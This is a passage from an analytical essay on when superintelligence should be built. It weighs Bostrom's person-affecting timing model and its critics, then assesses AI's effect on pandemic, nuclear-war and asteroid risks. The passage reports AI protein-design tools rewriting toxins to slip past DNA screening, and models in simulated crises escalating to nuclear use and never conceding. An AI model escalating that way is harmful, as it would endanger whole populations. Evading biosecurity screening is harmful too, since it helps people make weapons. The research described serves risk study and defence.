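| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.03% |
| 15% cap on computing power, from January 2027 | about a year | 0.1% |

The delays aren't strictly comparable, since the first postpones dangerous capabilities, the second and third postpone superintelligence, and the last postpones the rapid growth in capabilities that might lead to it. But each adds only a tiny background risk, which is hardly a reason to reject it.

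Critics mostly complain that the measures are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Larsen and Dean think even the year their own plan would gain is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks this would probably require an international agreement.

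Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much time they would leave for safety work. There might be ten years with strong international cooperation, or one to three if the US government acted alone. A leading company using only its own lead would have two to nine months. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the ten-year plan would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If building advanced AI today carries a 10% risk, ten years of safety work would have to bring that below about 9.1% to be worth the wait.

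## Counting each living person's death as the background risk

If only existential catastrophe counts, a ten-year delay that adds one percentage point of background risk does little harm. But about 170,000 people die every day, so more than 600 million would die during those ten years, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could have saved many of them, their deaths also count against waiting.

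Bostrom's earlier arguments for AI were about humanity's survival. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He therefore replaces humanity's risk of extinction with each living person's risk of dying.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation, and success would bring many more years of better health. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe.

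### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

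Suppose that building superintelligence has a chance a of killing everyone at once. The average person's remaining life is then (1 − a) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

a < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

More generally, let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m1 the chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then increases a person's expected quality-adjusted years if

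a < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

This has the same form as the break-even formula for humanity, with years of life in place of survival probabilities. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit falls to one third, or to two thirds if all 60 years are twice as good.

Compounding annual risks is much more reliable for individual deaths than for extinction, because death rates are based on millions of recorded lives. Disputes about how dangerous the world will be in the year 3000 are also irrelevant here, because without new medicine almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century.

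The main uncertainty is now how long people would live with AI, and nobody has data on that. A life of 1,400 years requires AI to stop human aging, everyone to get the treatment, and the annual death rate to stay at 0.07% for many centuries. Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and illnesses that kill 20-year-olds, but it is conservative only if the treatment works.

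The exact number of years has fairly little effect on the limit, since even 400 years would give 90%. Doubt about whether AI would extend life at all lowers the limit more, but a 10% chance of 1,400 years, with no change otherwise, still gives an average of 176 years and a limit of 77%. The very long lives dominate this average, just as the lowest hazard rates dominate a long-run survival estimate.

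They dominate it much less for people who care more about the near future. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3% a year, which has the same effect as adding three percentage points to both death rates. The table uses this rate for the simple choice between launching now and never launching, assuming quality of life doesn't change.

| What a successful launch does | Highest acceptable AI risk | The same, with a 3% discount rate |
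|---|---|---|
| Raises remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| Raises it from 40 years to 60 | 33% | 15% |
| Has a 10% chance of raising it to 1,400, and otherwise changes nothing | 77% | 7% |

Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk is well below every figure in the middle column, but above the last figure in the right column. So the 97% depends mostly on being sure of the 1,400 years and on valuing a year of life in 3400 as much as one next year. Better lives would partly offset the discounting. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%.

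Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. He replies that old age seems unappealing because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

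### How long to wait

Bostrom then allows for delay, using the trade-off in Damon Binder's model but replacing humanity's chance of dying with a person's own. If people have an average of 40 years left, their constant death rate is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% annual existential risk used above for Binder's model. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Bostrom's model, people often accept risks of tens of percent. If AI risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's model.

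The next table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times, before any discounting.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% of itself | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
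| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people don't have to wait long if it is very fast.

Bostrom's other adjustments change these times by a few years at most when AI risk falls by 10% a year. At a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Making life after the launch twice as good shortens it to 6.7. He then accounts for most people being unwilling to take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This brings the wait back up to 8.4 years, so under this fairly cautious version of the model, the best time to launch is when AI still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

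These waiting times assume a constant death rate, but real death rates climb steeply in later life. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people alive today would die in the next ten years. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, or about 7% over ten years. The model has the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

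With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months. Correcting the death rate to 0.75%, with everything else in his model the same, lengthens the wait to about eleven years and lowers AI risk at launch from 19% to 6%. (The wait would be slightly shorter if the calculation allowed for today's population getting older.) The simple 97% result doesn't need this correction, because it uses only the average number of years left.

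### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they deploy it widely. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. At that stage, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with their work. He supposes that AI risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, then much more slowly. The risk would fall by almost half in the first 16 months or so.

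Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be developed quickly and then held back for a while before it is deployed. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and AI risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause once AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If the decision-maker can also speed up AGI, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% is to reach it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it. Deployment then comes about four years earlier than it would if AGI couldn't be sped up.

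By his own figures, this plan accepts more risk to humanity in order to save people who would otherwise die in those four years. AI risk at deployment would be about 10%, compared with 8% if AGI arrived on schedule and developers paused for 3.6 months. If developers skipped the pause and deployed AGI at once, the risk would be the full 20% under this plan, compared with about 12% if AGI had arrived on schedule.

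The pause might not happen. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but 1.3 years is longer than any current lead, so several companies, and probably several governments, would need to cooperate. He also lists many ways that attempting a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programs or turning a short moratorium into a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

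The best pause could also depend on what developers learn during it. Bostrom adds safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. Developers launch early after several passes and wait after failures. When the starting risk is unknown, testing in the five-year scenario lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. The benefit depends on whether developers are willing to act on a bad result.

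### People who care about more than their own lives

The most obvious objection, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that the calculation leaves out everyone who might live in the future. He originally planned to also analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk, but left that for later work, which he said "might never get done". In a 2003 paper, he had already shown that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for humanity if it lowers existential risk.

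The best time to wait can differ greatly between the two standpoints. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background existential risk is 0.1% a year. In Binder's model, humanity does best by waiting about 30 years, which gives it a 96% chance of survival. Bostrom's eight-month wait gives it an 81% chance.

An analysis that leaves out future people can still count what living people want for them. Commenting on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than years of healthy life. He wrote that they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand.

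Bostrom replied that people care about their parents as well as their children. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, so he expected these wishes to roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

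The reply about parents and children is reasonable, but putting off the wish for humanity to continue is harder to justify. A person-affecting view can count that wish when the people who hold it already exist. Suppose someone cares about humanity's survival as much as about their own remaining life without AI, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. With a 3% discount rate, counting this wish lowers the highest AI risk they should accept from 44% to 28% if AI offers 1,400 years of life, and from 15% to 8% if it offers 60.

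Without discounting, the same concern lowers the limit only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years of life outweighs almost any other concern. But it can still change the timing a lot. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would be about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and AI risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

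Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticized the paper more harshly, comparing its standpoint to that of a person who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others they kill to avoid it. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The comparison with a killer is unfair, because the calculation gives every living person's life equal weight. The point about earlier generations is stronger, but it applies only where the chance of success was high enough to justify the risk. Even by Bostrom's reasoning, a medieval ruler with a one-in-a-million chance of making everyone live 1,400 years should have refused the gamble.

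Bostrom answered that he was working out what one ethical view implies, as philosophers often do, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people lived happy lives. His objection seems right, and it is a problem for a calculation that gives humanity's continuation no weight.

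### Everyone dying at once

In his conclusions, Bostrom notes that the chance of AI killing everyone can also be read as the share of people it is expected to kill. His model therefore treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20% of people. Most people would see a large difference. If 20% of people died, billions of survivors could raise children and rebuild, whereas a 20% chance of extinction is a one-in-five chance that nobody could. The certain deaths are also easier to recognize as monstrous, since they mean killing more than 1.6 billion people so that the rest can live longer.

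An AI catastrophe differs in the same way from the ordinary deaths in the model. Nearly all of the eight billion people alive today will die within a century if medicine doesn't improve. An AI catastrophe would kill the same people sooner and leave nobody after them. Adding up lost years of life counts the earlier deaths but not the loss of future generations.

Bostrom suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than 97%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. But one commenter pointed out that people might survive in permanent servitude, perhaps because a few powerful people had aligned the AI to themselves. The model doesn't account for lives worse than death. It also assumes that everyone would get the long lives, not only those who could pay for them.

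### Whose operation it is

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Kulveit complained that in the surgery comparison, a planner who maximizes years of healthy life makes the decision without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from someone setting out the trade-offs. He also expects that the process that determines when AI arrives will not be morally ideal, so people need to know whether to push for it to arrive sooner or later.

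That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the comparison with heart surgery still doesn't fit. A heart patient bears the risk of surgery and gets the benefit, whereas a few companies and governments would make the choice about superintelligence for eight billion people whose interests conflict. Bostrom says old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date even earlier.

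In his own model, the best launch date differs greatly between young and old people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that he expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a year. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, which is typical at about age 80, should be willing to launch at an AI risk of about 32% if that risk is falling by 10% a year. No single date suits both, and averaging over the population doesn't mean that either has consented.

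Medicine might also extend people's lives without superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to do so. Bostrom does show how longer lives would affect the best pause. If death rates fell to 0.07% a year when AGI arrived but before anyone deployed it, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to about six. He told the commenters that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason for living people to favor waiting longer, but that it had been slow so far.

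### Jones and Barnett

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to Bostrom, the planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. That makes AI a state risk, so the danger compounds the longer the AI runs.

How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, further growth soon isn't worth any chance of extinction. But the total risk worth accepting rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. For someone who cares only about staying alive, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, so cutting their yearly chance of dying from disease by one percentage point would offset a 1% yearly risk of extinction. But if AI abolished ordinary death tomorrow,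 it would at first remove a risk of only about 0.75% a year for the average person alive today, although the benefit would grow as people aged.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, goes further than Bostrom and argues for accelerating AI. He thinks people should usually do what benefits the billions alive today or soon to be born, instead of giving them negligible weight because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defended similar priorities with evidence of how people behave. The commenter cited falling birth rates, the focus of most politics on the living, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

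This is good evidence that most people care more about the living than about distant generations, but not that they care nothing about humanity's future. Caring about the living is also not enough to justify acceleration. Getting superintelligence a year earlier could save at most about 0.75% of the people alive today, even if it ended all ordinary death immediately. If hurrying raised the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would on average kill more of them than it saved. McAleese guessed that each year of safety research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. If he is right, people who care only about those alive today should also want to wait.

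## What AI does to the risks of pandemics, war and asteroid impact

The case that AI lowers total risk depends on how much it would change other risks. Researchers have begun to measure how existing AI affects the chances of pandemics and war, and the evidence is mixed on whether it raises or lowers them. Asteroids are a simpler case, because astronomers have already dealt with much of the danger without advanced AI.

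### Pandemics

AI can help scientists design vaccines, but design is often the quick part. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorized the vaccine that December, after months of trials and manufacturing. Software that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Software could save far more time by finding a design for a virus like HIV, for which nobody has found one that works, or by helping scientists prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Specialized software can already do part of the design work. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built around a protein that researchers had designed on a computer.

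Earlier warning has a similar limit. Software at the Canadian company BlueDot flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Human editors at ProMED, a disease-reporting network, had sent an alert the night before. Both warnings came early enough to be useful, but most governments did little for weeks.

AI could also help stop an attack before it starts. Many companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software often missed them, though the proteins would probably still work. Because people had looked for this gap first, software makers were able to update their programs within months, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences most likely to work. The researchers tested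 this only on computers and made none of the proteins.

The largest study of expert opinion on how AI might increase the risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, had reached various levels of ability. The table gives the median expert's answers, and the last column shows the total risk over ten years if each annual rate stayed the same.

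| Supposition | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply that the risk is now 1.5% a year, five times their baseline.

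There are reasons not to take these estimates literally. Someone asked to suppose that AI passes a hard test by 2026 may also suppose that AI is improving quickly in other ways, so the increase may not be due entirely to the ability the test measures. A written test is also weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that directly. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' biological safety filters turned off. The rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five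 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result is only weakly reassuring about those models. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI because they would know what to ask and could recognize a wrong answer.

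Forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to finish, and 12% of those without. Most of them slightly lowered their estimates of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which experts linked passing a written test to a fivefold increase in risk. AI's main danger may lie in helping people who already have some skill, which a trial with novices can't detect. Or the experts in the earlier study may have read too much into the test.

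Experts forecast that the safeguards in the table's last row would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The safeguards would require AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and make the models hard to trick into helping, and would legally require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The AI measures can't work on models that anyone can already download, so more of the reduction would have to come from DNA screening.

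An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Nobody in the study estimated how a fivefold rise in such epidemics would change the risk of one that ended civilization. The two risks might rise together, but a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would be much harder to make, and AI might help more or less with making it than with making a less deadly one.

### War

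Better information could prevent an accidental war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Software that checked the satellite readings against other evidence within seconds might have spared him from guessing. But there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to train such software on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that crisis data differ from peacetime data, so a system that works well in peacetime could fail in a crisis.

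AI could also make arms treaties easier to verify, for example by counting missile launchers in satellite images. But a country that can count its rival's launchers may also be able to find the hidden ones. The rival could then fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack, which would give it a reason to fire first in a crisis.

There is some evidence that AI can help people reach agreement. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive political questions and preferred an AI's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This result may not carry over to weapons negotiations, where governments have far more to lose and more reason to lie.

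AI models differ widely in their advice on arms control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. GLM advised against cooperating with an arms control agreement in 72% of its answers, while ERNIE advised cooperating in 59%. Part of the reluctance to cooperate came from the limited choice of answers. When the models were allowed to reject the listed answers, they did so in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

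In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that the greater danger is AI's effect on leaders. AI can flood them with false, misleading or poorly explained information faster than they can absorb it, when they already struggle to grasp what a nuclear war would mean. Slovic and Lin argue that this could lead to war even if AI never launches a weapon or recommends a strike.

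Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read that the United States could win a ground war with Iran, or could end it sooner and save American troops with a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. In a separate group, told that it would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't intensify in proportion to the number of victims.

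The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 now looked like the moderate choice. Everyone had accurate casualty figures throughout, so Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate won't be enough. The experiment is good evidence about how people judge nuclear options, and it suggests that an AI system that drew up a leader's list of options could influence the decision without saying anything false. It doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger, because no AI took part and the participants weren't leaders. A human adviser could also influence a decision this way.

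A case from spring 2026 shows how a false AI output can reach military decision-makers. An intelligence report circulated during the Iran war warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war" and called it "entirely false."

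Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to become nuclear and then kill everyone. Martin Hellman's method multiplies the chances of such steps, and here people intervened before the first one. The incident is much better evidence that AI can create new ways for a crisis to start than that the result could be extinction. It also shows that human checks can catch such errors, though nobody outside the military knows how many similar incidents there have been.

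AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the public's fear of AI starting a nuclear war is misplaced, because no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life or blindly follow its advice. American law calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

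The essay still predicts that AI will make nuclear war more likely. Governments that believe the leader in AI will win everything feel less secure as they race. They also can't count a rival's AI capability the way they could count its ships, so they may misjudge who would win a war. And AI helps steer hypersonic missiles that can get close before anyone detects them, which could cut the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Like Slovic and Lin, the essay expects the danger to come through human decisions. But the case of the Chinese ship is a reason to doubt its confidence that people won't follow AI's advice. An analyst trusted a chatbot, everyone else trusted the report, and American forces started preparing without a president having to trust the chatbot.

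### What models do in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what models would do if people did ask them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. A typical game lasted about 16 turns, and on each turn both players chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. News reports presented this figure as how often the models resorted to nuclear weapons, but actual use was less common, though still frequent by historical standards. Each of the three models used battlefield nuclear weapons or went further in 64% to 86% of its games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and two other games reached it when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of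 the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne couldn't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, the result fits the worry about machines and weapons that leave people less time to decide.

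Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. In their crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Jensen's rate is per answer and Payne's is per game. A 1.9% chance on each of 16 turns compounds to a 26% chance of nuclear use per game. That is still far below 64%, so the setting must matter too. Payne's models faced an opponent and could win or lose, whereas Jensen's gave a single piece of advice about a scenario.

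Neither rate is an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis, since the models in both studies are now dated and nobody plans to give a chatbot the president's authority. The more useful finding may be that the models' advice is unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the answer could change. Nobody can yet verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically in military use, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

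### The school in Minab

The dispute over AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war concerns a strike on the first day of the war, 28 February, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. The missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

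Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike on an Iranian primary school. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report on the findings, gives more detail. American intelligence had listed the site as military years before. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven, the AI-enabled battlefield system made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

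Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, and by late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but has not released the results.

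On these accounts, the false entry was older than the war, and a careful human check would probably have caught it, so it is too simple to say that AI bombed a school. But some of the staff thought the system was checking the data, while the company that made it says it was never meant to do that, so possibly nobody was checking. The same misunderstanding about a missile-warning system would be far more dangerous.

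### The net effect on war

Nobody has published an estimate, comparable to the epidemic study, of how AI changes the yearly risk of nuclear war. Such an estimate would need AI's effect on each step in Hellman's chain, including how often crises occur and how likely they are to turn nuclear. If AI made crises 50% more frequent and changed nothing else, the yearly rate of nuclear war would rise by half. If it also halved the chance that a crisis turned nuclear, the rate would be a quarter lower than it is now. The recent evidence is mostly about AI starting or worsening crises, but cases where AI prevented or calmed one would rarely make the news.

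Other changes will make AI's effect hard to isolate. Kimball points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" weapons for regional wars.

Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 2% for ten years. The chance of a nuclear war in that decade would rise by almost nine percentage points. If at most one nuclear war in 2,000 is an existential catastrophe, as the 80,000 Hours figures imply, existential risk would rise by at most about 0.004 points. AI's effect on war therefore matters much more for the expected number of deaths than for humanity's chance of survival, unless future wars become far more lethal.

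### Asteroids

Astronomers have cut the estimated risk of a large impact by searching for asteroids. Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometers across hits Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids of that size that come near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it this century, so Ord put the chance for the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids more than ten kilometers across, which are the most likely to threaten human survival, he put the chance at 1 in 1.5 million for an average century and less than 1 in 150 million for the next hundred years.

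The asteroid surveys showed that this century happens to be safe, but they didn't change any asteroid's path. If astronomers ever find an asteroid on a collision course, somebody will have to deflect it.

NASA tested that in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters across that orbits a larger one. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as a success. The impact shortened the period by about 33 minutes, partly because the ejected debris gave the asteroid an extra push. The spacecraft steered itself for the last few hours using navigation software written for that one task.

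The test doesn't show that people could stop every impact. A ten-kilometer asteroid has about 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting one would take a much larger push or many more years of warning. A comet from the outer solar system might be detected less than two years before impact. A superintelligence could perhaps help in these cases in ways that existing programs can't.

Software already does much of the searching for asteroids. In June 2025 the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images, and programs had found 2,104 unknown asteroids in about ten hours of its observations. Seven came near Earth, and none was dangerous. Machine learning mainly helps by separating real objects from camera faults and satellite trails. Better programs can also find more asteroids without a new telescope by linking faint sightings from different nights, including in old images.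 More than half of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters are still undiscovered, and one of those could destroy a city or a region. Finding them would save lives on average, but it would hardly change the risk of extinction.

AI could raise the impact risk if it made asteroids easy to move, because whoever can push one away from Earth might also be able to push one toward it. David Thorstad worried about this military use. The concern is remote at present because suitable asteroids are rare and aiming one would take years, during which other countries could see it with their telescopes.

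The remaining risk from asteroid impacts is so small that preventing it can justify almost no AI risk. Ord estimates this risk at one in a million per century, a rate that would take about ten million years to add up to the 10% risk he gives for AI. Waiting ten years for a safer AI would add an impact risk of one in ten million. Work done in that time would offset this by lowering AI risk from 10% to 9.99999%.

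### Specialized tools and superintelligence

Most of the successes so far came from tools that do one kind of job, such as designing a protein, checking a DNA order or steering a spacecraft. None of them could take over the world. Since these tools don't depend on superintelligence, the risk they remove shouldn't be counted as a benefit of superintelligence.

Suppose that vaccines, outbreak detection and DNA screening halved the total hazard from engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, the background risk over a century would fall from 9% to 7.5%. A superintelligence that removed all of that background risk would then lower total risk only if its own risk were below 7.5%, rather than below 9%. One with an 8% risk would therefore raise total risk, although it would have lowered it without these tools.

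Specialized tools can still be dangerous. The programs whose protein designs got past DNA screening were specialized, and so are the systems that help steer hypersonic missiles. They don't pose the danger people attribute to superintelligence, which is that it would pursue its own goals and nobody could stop it. Their dangers depend on who uses them, so controls on customers and orders are more useful.

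The two kinds of AI are also becoming harder to separate, because people can now connect specialized biological tools, which drive much of AI's progress in biology, to general AI agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, is about the risks of that combination. An agent could run a tool for novices who don't know how to use it, giving them some of the help that the 2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't provide.

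Specialized tools are least useful against dangers nobody has foreseen, because people have to know what a tool should do before they can build it. If superintelligence has a large advantage over these tools in protecting people, it is probably against unforeseen dangers.

### If risk rises before it falls

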